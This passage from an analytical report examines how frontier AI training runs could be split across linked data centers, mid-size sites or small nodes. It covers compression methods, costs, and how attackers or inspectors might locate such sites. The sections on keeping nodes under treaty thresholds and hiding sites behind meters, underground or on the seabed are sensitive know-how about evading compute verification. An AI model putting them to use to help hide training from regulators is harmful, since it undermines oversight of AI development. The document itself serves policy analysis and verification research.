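In the running example, 4-bit values reduce an exchange from 200 to 50 gigabytes. Sending this over 100 steps takes 4 seconds per step at 1 Gbps, which fits within a five-second step. At 100 Mbps, it takes 40 seconds per step, which is too long. Streaming DiLoCo therefore suits data centers with a good commercial connection, but large models on household-speed links need stronger compression.

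### Sending only the largest changes

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced SparseLoCo, in which each site sends only the largest few percent of its changes, with 2 bits for each value. Throwing the rest away would lose a great deal of information, so the site saves it and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. This is called *error feedback*. If eᵢ is what site i has saved, then in each round:

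aᵢ(t) = β × eᵢ(t−1) + Δᵢ(t)

sentᵢ(t) = the largest entries of aᵢ(t), rounded to 2 bits

eᵢ(t) = aᵢ(t) − sentᵢ(t)

If a parameter changes slightly in the same direction every round, the changes eventually add up to a total large enough to send. The sites then average what they have received and subtract the average from the shared parameters. There is no separate momentum term, because the saved remainder has much the same effect. Adding this kind of compression to DiLoCo while keeping the momentum made the model considerably worse.

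In tests with a 512-million-parameter model and eight workers, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 while sending about 17 megabytes every 15 steps. DiLoCo reached 2.76 with 512 megabytes at the same interval, and ordinary data parallelism reached 2.69 with about a gigabyte at every step. With 50 steps between exchanges, going from eight workers to 32 raised SparseLoCo's best loss from 2.78 to 2.88 and DiLoCo's from 2.81 to 2.93, so loss may be higher still with hundreds of small nodes.

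The 150-fold compression in the running example comes from a real run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports compression of more than 146 times in training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with SparseLoCo. The run sent 64 of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, which averages about 0.22 bits per parameter. That is 146 times smaller than a 32-bit value but only 73 times smaller than the 16-bit values in the example. At 73-fold compression, the example's exchange would take about 219 seconds instead of 107, or 4.4 seconds per step. That just fits inside a five-second step, but only if the site can send and compute at the same time.

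Receiving updates is harder than sending them. The partial sums in a ring normally stay the same size as they travel, but sparse updates from different sites mostly change different parameters, so their sum would grow with each site added. Each Covenant participant therefore downloaded everyone else's update. With 20 participants, each site in the example would have to download about 52 gigabytes per exchange, which would take over an hour at 100 Mbps. The sites would need much faster download links or much longer intervals between exchanges.

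Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes between exchanges and that each exchange took 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing. INTELLECT-1, a model about a seventh of the size, had needed 8.3 minutes per exchange. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated upload limit of 110 Mbps, because one participant's update of about 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. The actual links were probably faster. The result is good evidence that the compression works in practice, but weaker evidence of how slow a connection can be.

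### Models too big for one site

Every method so far requires each site to hold a whole copy of the model. In the Streaming DiLoCo setup that Douillard and colleagues describe, the parameters and the inner optimizer's state take 12 bytes per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 terabytes before counting intermediate results. A small node of 48 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, has 3.84 terabytes, which is enough for at most 320 billion parameters, and in practice fewer.

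*Pipeline parallelism* removes this limit by dividing the model's layers among sites. The first site runs the data through the early layers and sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the second site, which runs them through the next layers, and so on. Gradients then travel back along the chain. To avoid leaving most sites idle, the developer splits each batch into small portions and feeds them through one after another, as on an assembly line.

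Traffic between neighboring sites depends on the batch size and the width of the model (how many values represent each token), not on the number of parameters. At Covenant-72B's width of 8,192 and two bytes per value, a batch of 4 million tokens moves about 66 gigabytes across each boundary in each direction, less than the 200-gigabyte gradient in the running example. This may be why *CrossPipe* (2025) finds pipeline parallelism the most feasible way to train across data centers with good connections. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a working test with 64 Huawei chips in three data centers joined by an optical network.

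Pipelines are at a disadvantage on slow links because each site must send its activations to the next one immediately, rather than waiting 50 steps. Compressing activations is also riskier than compressing gradients. Gradient compression errors are partly independent across sites and tend to average out, as *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains, but activation compression errors accumulate with depth because each layer works from the distorted output of the one before.

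*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports compressing this traffic by up to 99% without slowing learning, and training models with billions of parameters over links as slow as 80 Mbps. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes pipeline-parallel decentralized training as well established and points to a public run that used the compression method, but *ResBM* (2026) still regards pipelines as the main bottleneck and considers low-communication data parallelism relatively mature. *ResBM*'s more cautious view seems right for frontier models, which are much larger and train for longer.

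Developers can also combine the approaches. In one arrangement that Rahman models, each pipeline consists of several nodes that together hold one copy of the model, and the pipelines synchronize using DiLoCo. Small nodes can then train a model too large for any one of them to hold, but a pipeline stops if any of its nodes stops, unless the owner can reroute the work.

### Letting sites fail or fall behind

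Streaming DiLoCo requires the sites to stay in step, so one that stalls soon delays the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their system at Google has several *learners*, each a group of chips training its own copy of the model, and a *syncer*, a program on ordinary processors that maintains the shared parameters.

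Each learner trains continuously, without waiting for the others. In the main experiments, the team divided the model into 24 fragments. At each step, the syncer collects one fragment from the learners that are ready, computes the outer update and sends the result back about two steps later. It needs a minimum number of learners to proceed, which the team usually set at one, but it waits briefly for more if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update, and none to those that are missing.

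After a short absence, a learner resumes with slightly outdated parameters and catches up through the normal exchanges. After a longer one, it copies the current state from a healthy learner while the others continue to train. The owner can add new learners in the same way. In one experiment, quadrupling the number of learners for part of the run cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism with the same extra chips.

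To test how the system handles breakdowns, the team simulated clusters much larger than the one it was using. It assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Whenever a simulated chip failed, the team left out the data that the chip and its neighbors would have processed. The table gives *goodput*, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training.

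| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, stops for every failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, can continue without failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Data parallelism does badly even when it can continue without the failed chips, because the whole cluster has to pause and reorganize after each failure. With eight learners, only an eighth of the cluster pauses, so eight learners on 1.2 million chips achieve the same goodput as a conventional cluster of 150,000.

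The failures barely affected the quality of the model. The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight learners, at the failure rate of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training without failures. For a smaller model trained without failures, going from eight to 16 learners left the text score unchanged but lowered the image score from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce this loss.

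A test with mixed hardware showed why the short wait for other learners matters. Four learners used one type of Google chip and four used another, so the slowest were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. When it went ahead with whichever were ready, goodput rose to 100%, but the image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short wait, goodput stayed at 100% and the image score was 37.0. An owner could therefore use older chips, or whatever was available elsewhere, without slowing down the newest ones.

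The team also ran a real test across the United States, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Training went about as fast as with all eight in one data center, while data parallelism across the same sites was more than ten times slower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with data parallelism is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning to use it on this scale would have arranged faster links.

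These experiments are encouraging for distributed training, but they used models far smaller than those at the frontier. The simulated failures were also milder than the permanent loss of several entire sites, because chips failed at random and later returned to service.

### Data parallelism over dedicated fiber

A developer that can afford enough fiber doesn't need any of these methods. In Epoch AI's scenario, the 23 large sites could average their gradients at every step, as they would in one building. Distance would add little delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so it would cross the whole 4,800-kilometer network in about 24 milliseconds, while a step takes five seconds.

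The difficulty is link capacity. With 23 sites in a ring, each would send about 383 gigabytes per step for a 100-billion-parameter model. Sending that within five seconds would require a link of more than 600 Gbps, and a model ten times larger would require more than 6,000 Gbps. Links this fast are possible because a fiber can carry many channels on different wavelengths of light, but the owner has to buy or build the route and the equipment at both ends. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training a much smaller model, with 5 billion parameters, across eight data centers with one-second steps. To keep the chips computing 90% of the time, data parallelism needed 183 Gbps, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3 Gbps, or 0.75 Gbps with 4-bit values.

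Fiber is expensive, but it gives the owner exactly the same training as a single cluster, with no new settings to tune and no loss of quality as the number of sites grows. For a company putting billions of dollars into a run, this is a strong reason to prefer fiber. But the sites still depend heavily on each other. A slow site delays all the others, and if a site or an essential link fails, the whole run pauses until the owner reorganizes it.

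Fiber is therefore the natural choice for linking large sites, where a few expensive routes serve a huge number of chips. The owner could still use DiLoCo between regions to make the run less fragile. Mid-size sites are better suited to Streaming or Decoupled DiLoCo, because a few gigabits per second is an ordinary commercial connection, while running high-capacity fiber to each of several dozen buildings would be a major project. Training on small nodes is hardest, because it may require heavy compression, pipelines and many copies of the model at once, and the losses from each add up.

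## How much of a frontier run can be spread out, and at what cost?

Two studies estimate the cost of dispersing a training run. Epoch AI costed a run over linked large sites, and Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, costed runs over small nodes. Epoch AI's run is 500 times the size of Rahman's largest. Nobody seems to have costed mid-size sites, although a government that feared missiles would probably choose them. The only way to estimate their cost is to interpolate between the figures for large sites and small nodes.

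### Linked large sites

In the 23-site scenario, Epoch AI supposes that a developer wants 10 gigawatts for a single pretraining run and can't get that much in one place, so it builds beside gas power plants with spare capacity. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days at 30% utilization, they would perform 5×10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as xAI used for Grok 4. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token.

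For a model of that size, Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each synchronization, which would add at most five days to the run, even if the chips sat idle during each one. This requires 6 million Gbps between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The network would still cost only about $410 million, with about $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for the switches. By comparison, the buildings would cost some $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

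The list of network costs seems incomplete because its assumptions don't include transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 Gbps per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at each end, or 345,000 transceivers for the whole ring. At $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion, about four times the quoted cost of the network. That is less than 1% of what the buildings and chips would cost, so the conclusion still holds.

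The assumption about batch size matters more. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments that the developer could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens without much waste, which gives the chips almost five seconds of work between synchronizations. The largest batches used to train DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and synchronizing could lengthen the run by as much as 80% unless the chips kept computing in the meantime. More fiber would shorten synchronization, but light would still take about 24 milliseconds to get around the network.

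Developers therefore stay on single campuses for reasons other than cost. Epoch AI expects them to prefer one campus whenever they can get the power, because long links add points of failure, building across several states requires many permits, and some future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. It predicts single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and networks of sites for projects above ten gigawatts. It also briefly considers using more than 1,000 sites and sees little advantage in that, except perhaps for concealment, which might matter to a government expecting an attack but not to a company looking for electricity.

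### What developers already do

Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several data center buildings, and OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 in more than one building. Epoch AI infers from the number of chips the Gemini run would have needed that there were probably two to four buildings, close together and perhaps on the same campus. Splitting a run between buildings that close together does little to protect it from missiles. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method over a longer distance, on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

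In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new data center near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company wants a network of sites to work on one training job, and that the sites are far apart because of the availability of land and power. In the same article, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

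Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States in a year. If this figure counts each strand in a cable separately, as the industry usually does, it is about a sixth of the fiber Epoch AI's design would need. A large company could therefore build such a network, though it would take about six years at that pace.

Microsoft's two accounts describe the network's purpose but don't name a model trained across the two sites. The company finished its first Wisconsin data center only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026), so the link can't have joined two complete sites before then. Google's more recent test with eight learners across the United States was more dispersed, but the model had only 12 billion parameters. Frontier developers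 have thus shown that they can train across a handful of sites, but none appears to have announced a frontier run across tens of sites.

### Small nodes

Rahman looks at dispersal as a problem for regulators, and imagines a developer evading a treaty that would require it to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The developer keeps every node below that limit, connects the nodes at 100 Mbps, and trains for up to 740 days.

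Rahman's simulator starts with the operations that all the nodes perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor, η. The result is the amount of computing that would have done the same job in a single cluster. Four losses make up the factor:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first factor, η_H, accounts for the loss from synchronizing only every H steps. It equals 1 − α × log₁₀H, where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so synchronizing every 50 steps wastes around 9% of the computation. Compressing the updates wastes about 1% (η_comp = 0.99). The factor η_rep accounts for the loss from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. This loss is usually the largest, and leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation useful. The last factor, η_act, applies only if the developer uses pipelines and has to compress activations.

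A further adjustment, χ, accounts for the nodes' limited memory. Sixteen H100s can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters, which is small for a large run. The developer can compensate by training it on more data, but a larger model would use the same compute more efficiently. Multiplying by χ gives the compute that a run in one cluster, with the best balance of model size and data, would have needed to produce an equally good model.

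The table gives the cheapest arrangements the simulator found. The last column compares each arrangement's hardware cost with that of a single cluster doing the same training in the same time, at Rahman's H100 prices and the 40% utilization that the results imply.

| Training compute reached (FLOP) | Nodes | η | After quality adjustment (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Multiple of single-cluster cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
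| 1.3×10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.2 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million | 3 |
| 2.1×10^25 | 101 | 0.26 | 7.8×10^24 | $91 million | 4 |
| 3.8×10^25 | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million | 12 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion | 38 |

Small nodes are affordable at 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's extra obligations begin, but very wasteful at 10^26. The value of η rises in the last row because the developer has switched to pipelines of two nodes each, but the chips are mostly idle. The 4,706 nodes contain about 75,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization would perform 3.8×10^27 operations in 740 days. In the simulator they perform about 2.5×10^26, a fifteenth as many, presumably because they are waiting for activations to cross a slow connection. Faster connections would greatly reduce the cost of hardware. To reach 10^25 FLOP,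 the developer needs $2.8 billion of hardware at 10 Mbps, $31 million at 100 Mbps and $13 million at 1 Gbps.

The quality adjustment is probably too harsh in the middle rows. Companies deliberately train models on more data than the ideal ratio calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to serve. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but Epoch AI notes that recent open models have used up to 480, or 24 times as many. The run with 625 nodes exceeds the ideal by a factor of 26, so a commercial developer might find its ratio acceptable. The run with 4,706 nodes is harder to justify because it exceeds the ideal by a factor of 51.

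For a state in a race, the 740 days are a bigger difficulty. The limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest run = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Anyone who trains for longer than this limit would do better to start later, with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman gets 740 days by assuming that a treaty has slowed all three. At unregulated growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. In that time the 625 nodes would reach only 7×10^24 FLOP, so a racing state would need more small nodes to reach even 10^25.

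Rahman acknowledges that these results go far beyond the evidence. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and the simulator extends them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Epoch AI makes a simpler extrapolation from some of the same experiments. Going from one copy to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, which suggests that 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a single cluster. By the same rule, 625 copies would need about 3.5 times the compute, roughly half of Rahman's estimate of 6.6 times for 625 nodes. Nobody has tested either estimate at this scale.

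### The record so far

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Rahman describes it as the largest published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026, and reports that it matched Llama-2-70B, a 2023 Meta model, with substantially less training data. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Those runs ranged from 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it left the gap about as wide as before. A 10^26 FLOP run would take about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

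If internet training kept growing twentyfold a year, it would cover that distance in less than two years. The obstacle is finding enough chips. Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, was the largest that Epoch AI found, and at its December 2025 speed it would have needed three and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At its peak, it could have performed about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days.

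This gap is a poor guide to what a government could do with its own chips and better connections. But the record shows that nobody has yet made small nodes work at anything near the scale of a frontier run.

### How big does a run have to be?

Developers have lately needed less compute than outsiders thought. Even some of the Claude models that set new records in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on the article by Kaplan. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. In the forum post, backslashN adds that many of the models used considerably less, and that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

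A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, at 40% utilization, would require:

10^26 ÷ (9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 H100s

This is fewer than the 39,000 in the earlier example because the higher assumed utilization more than offsets the shorter time. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network but not cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The run would use less than a twentieth of that.

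If the run were divided among 20 sites, each would need 1,600 chips and about 2.3 megawatts. About 200 of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, could do the same work in the same time, so each site would need about ten racks.

A big data center could also finish such a run very quickly. Epoch AI puts the effective training speed of the largest ones, such as Microsoft's Atlanta site, at about 3×10^20 FLOP per second with 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about four days if the developer can use batches large enough to keep all the chips busy. A developer with several such sites therefore doesn't need to spread out a run of this size unless it is worried about losing them.

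Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not all, so we can't assume that every frontier run uses 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3×10^26 FLOP and that the company's next large pretraining run might take 1.5×10^27. Even as a guess, the second figure is a useful test. A run of that size would need about 490,000 H100s for 90 days and 680 megawatts. Splitting it across 20 sites would require 34 megawatts at each, and keeping each site at 2.3 megawatts would take 300 sites.

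A state that wants to lead must therefore spread out more computing than one that wants to catch up. Nesov also thinks that newer methods give about three times as much capability per operation. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP. A government that knew the methods could reproduce last year's best model with a run small enough for 20 modest sites. Staying ahead of everybody would keep requiring larger runs, which would be harder to disperse.

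### Mid-size sites

The 20 sites with 1,600 H100s each are at the small end of the mid-size range, but they avoid the worst problems of small nodes. A trillion-parameter model, at 12 bytes per parameter, would need 12 terabytes of memory before intermediate results, and each site has 128 terabytes. Every site can therefore hold a whole copy, so the run needs neither pipelines between sites nor an undersized model. This largely removes two of the losses in Rahman's simulator, and the remaining loss comes mostly from averaging 20 copies.

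Rahman's results suggest that using small nodes causes only a moderate loss of efficiency if the connections are good. Sixteen nodes with 1 Gbps links, which are fast enough for those small models to synchronize every two steps, have an efficiency of 0.82, so a run needs about 1.2 times as much compute as it would on a single cluster. Epoch AI's rule is less favorable, at 1.8 times as much for 20 copies. At Rahman's prices, an H100 costs about $50,000 with its share of the servers and network, so the chips for the basic run cost $1.6 billion. The extra chips would cost between about $350 million and $1.3 billion.

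Each site would need a faster connection than an ordinary office has, but not an exotic one. For a trillion-parameter model, each would need about 15 Gbps if the sites used Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit values and synchronized every 100 steps, with each step taking five seconds. Synchronizing every two steps, as in Rahman's example, would require far more bandwidth.

Alternatively, the owner could lay dedicated fiber and train exactly as in one building. Synchronizing a trillion-parameter model at every five-second step takes roughly 6,000 Gbps, which eight channels on a single pair of fibers could carry. At the $53,000 per kilometer that Epoch AI assumes, 4,800 kilometers of buried cable would cost around $260 million. That is about a sixth of the cost of the chips, whereas the whole network in the 10-gigawatt design cost a fraction of 1%. The shares differ because digging a trench costs the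 same however many chips it serves. An owner who could lease existing fiber would pay less.

The two approaches give a premium of roughly 15% to 80%, probably nearer the bottom of that range because a state can choose the cheaper method. This rough estimate leaves out the extra staff, spare parts and guards for 20 sites, and any discounts a developer loses by building small. However, small sites might get electricity sooner. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and a building that needs two or three megawatts doesn't have to join that queue.

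Spreading the run over 200 sites would be much harder. Each site would have 160 chips and 12.8 terabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model would leave almost no room for intermediate results. Epoch AI's rule implies that the run would need 2.8 times as much compute as it would on a single cluster. Adding chips would solve the memory problem but nearly triple the bill. For a run of this size, dispersal is fairly cheap up to tens of sites and becomes expensive somewhere in the low hundreds.

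If those estimates are about right, a government could multiply the number of aim points by 20 for a few hundred million dollars. However, no developer has demonstrated distributed training at this scale, and the first attempt would surely run into difficulties the estimates leave out. A government that waited until it felt threatened would have to solve them in a hurry.

### Reinforcement learning, experiments and serving

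The sizing example treats all 10^26 operations as pretraining. Reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy because the model generates long attempts at each problem, and generation is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic. If half the operations went to reinforcement learning and the chips were a quarter as efficient at it, the run would need about 80,000 H100s to finish in the same 90 days.

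But that part of the run is easier to spread. Many machines can write attempts independently, using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, and send back only the text and its score. A smaller group of chips then uses the results to update the model. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way with more than 800 nodes. Writing the attempts took four times as much compute as the updates, so only a fifth of the compute needed tightly coordinated training.

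Much of a model's capability may come from the stages after pretraining, which is the hardest stage to spread out. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. These comparisons are approximate because the companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic's evaluation settings varied, but they suggest that a developer could improve a model considerably after pretraining.

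Experiments and serving take up most of a developer's chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the allocation of compute as something the public should be able to track separately. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the kind of disclosure that would make this possible with an invented company that devotes 64% of its compute to making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. If final training runs took about a tenth of that 64%, close to their share of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, they would use only about 6% of the company's compute.

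Most of the rest of an AI program, apart from the largest experiments, consists of separate jobs that a company can run in different places without distributed training methods. A state that wanted its whole AI program to survive an attack would need far more than 20 sites of 2.3 megawatts, but it could spread out most of the program with little loss of efficiency.

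## Can an attacker find the sites and tell what they are doing?

An attacker has to locate a site and then find out whether it is part of the targeted training run. A satellite image can be enough to locate a large campus, but it rarely shows what the chips inside are doing. Both tasks are easy when a company builds an enormous campus and publicizes what it will train there, so writers often treat them as one. Spreading a run across more sites makes it harder almost immediately to tell which sites are involved, but the sites themselves become harder to locate only once they are fairly small.

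### How analysts find large sites

Epoch AI's public map of AI data centers shows that outsiders can find these sites without secret sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centers in one Mississippi county, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

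The analysts also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. They count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat the fans can remove, and from that work out the site's power and number of chips. Where another estimate was available, theirs was between 77% and 118% of it. But they can still be badly wrong, as when they mistook one type of cooler for another and calculated that a single Microsoft building used 1.5 gigawatts. Permits help to catch such errors. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the owner, the address and the number of buildings planned. Thermal images from drones help to show when a site starts operating.

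The map covered 13 of the largest American sites when it launched, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put the map's coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is impressive for a private group using public documents and commercial images, and an intelligence agency should do better.

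Epoch AI acknowledges that its map misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. The map also covers mostly American sites, and permits are harder to find in many other countries. The United States is therefore easier for an attacker to study than China, where the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building.

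### What disappears as sites shrink

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how these signals weaken as a site gets smaller. The table gives its findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Usefulness of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good |
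| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | Poor |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | None |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one such study doesn't establish the smallest site an intelligence agency could find.

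Electricity use becomes less distinctive in much the same way. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A 100-kilowatt load could also go unnoticed among the millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers in the United States alone. An attacker must also be able to collect the data. Satellites can photograph a rival's territory without permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and monitoring power use normally requires the utility's help.

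A state that deliberately hides its sites can make them even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be difficult, but they can't rule it out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that putting that many on the seabed is feasible but makes sense only for an owner who values secrecy above cost, mainly because chips need so much hands-on maintenance. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. Maintenance would be easier in a mine or excavated cavity, and the owner could disguise the digging as ordinary mining.

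### From linked campuses to twenty smaller sites

Splitting training across linked large sites gives an attacker more targets, but they remain easy to find. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 23-site scenario uses 300 megawatts, 30 times the level at which satellite images become unreliable. Dedicated fiber may help the attacker, because a new high-capacity route between two campuses suggests that their owner wants them to work together, which pictures of the buildings can't show. This evidence is weak, since cloud companies connect their data centers for many reasons and an owner can lease existing fiber without digging a new route. But companies also advertise these networks to customers and investors, as Microsoft did when it linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites.

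In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suppose that a prohibited run needs 100,000 H100s. A single data center that large would probably be detectable, but the owner could instead use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think that is too little for power use to reveal it. (The earlier figure of 13 or 14 megawatts for 5,000 chips assumed newer, faster chips that use more power.) They expect that a government with the chips could hide each site and could easily afford a 30% increase in cost.

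The sites in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run are smaller still, with 1,600 H100s and about 2.3 megawatts each. Both examples fall below the 10-megawatt level, so satellites may no longer be enough once sites are only mid-size. The owner could also avoid building anything secret by renting space in ordinary data centers, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants to watch, and less on detecting data centers. Tracking is less useful to an attacker, who needs to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies smuggled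 chips and chips in sensitive military sites as particular blind spots.

An attacker searching for 20 sites one at a time is also unlikely to find them all. If it had an independent 80% chance of finding each site, it would expect to find 16, but would have only about a 1% chance of finding all 20. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the sites share an owner, a budget and a network. A single purchasing record or well-placed employee could expose them all.

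### Finding small nodes

A node of 16 H100s is invisible from orbit, but the local electricity company might notice it. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that such a node, with cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. That would be obvious on a residential meter and would also stand out on a commercial one, because most businesses use much less power when closed. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, the power company located cannabis growers who were stealing power by comparing the electricity entering local lines with what customers' meters recorded. By Parshall's estimate, there were about 4,000 growers at the peak, using 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

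The owner can respond by putting each node behind the meter of a larger business, and Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide one. Inspectors would then have to visit sites to find the nodes. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over two years, Parshall estimates that an evader would need about 130 nodes if their memory were unrestricted, or about 300 if each had only the memory of 16 H100s. These numbers are far below Rahman's 4,706 because Parshall revised Rahman's simulator and assumed connections ten times as fast. With 130 nodes, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year.

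Finding one node is a success for a regulator, who can seize it, question the technicians and follow the evidence to the others. An attacker who wants to stop the run needs to find a large share of the nodes, so random inspections would be of little help. To find half the nodes this way, inspectors would have to check about half the possible hosts, or nearly 120,000 sites. Doing this over two years would take twice as many inspections a year as the workplace safety agency makes.

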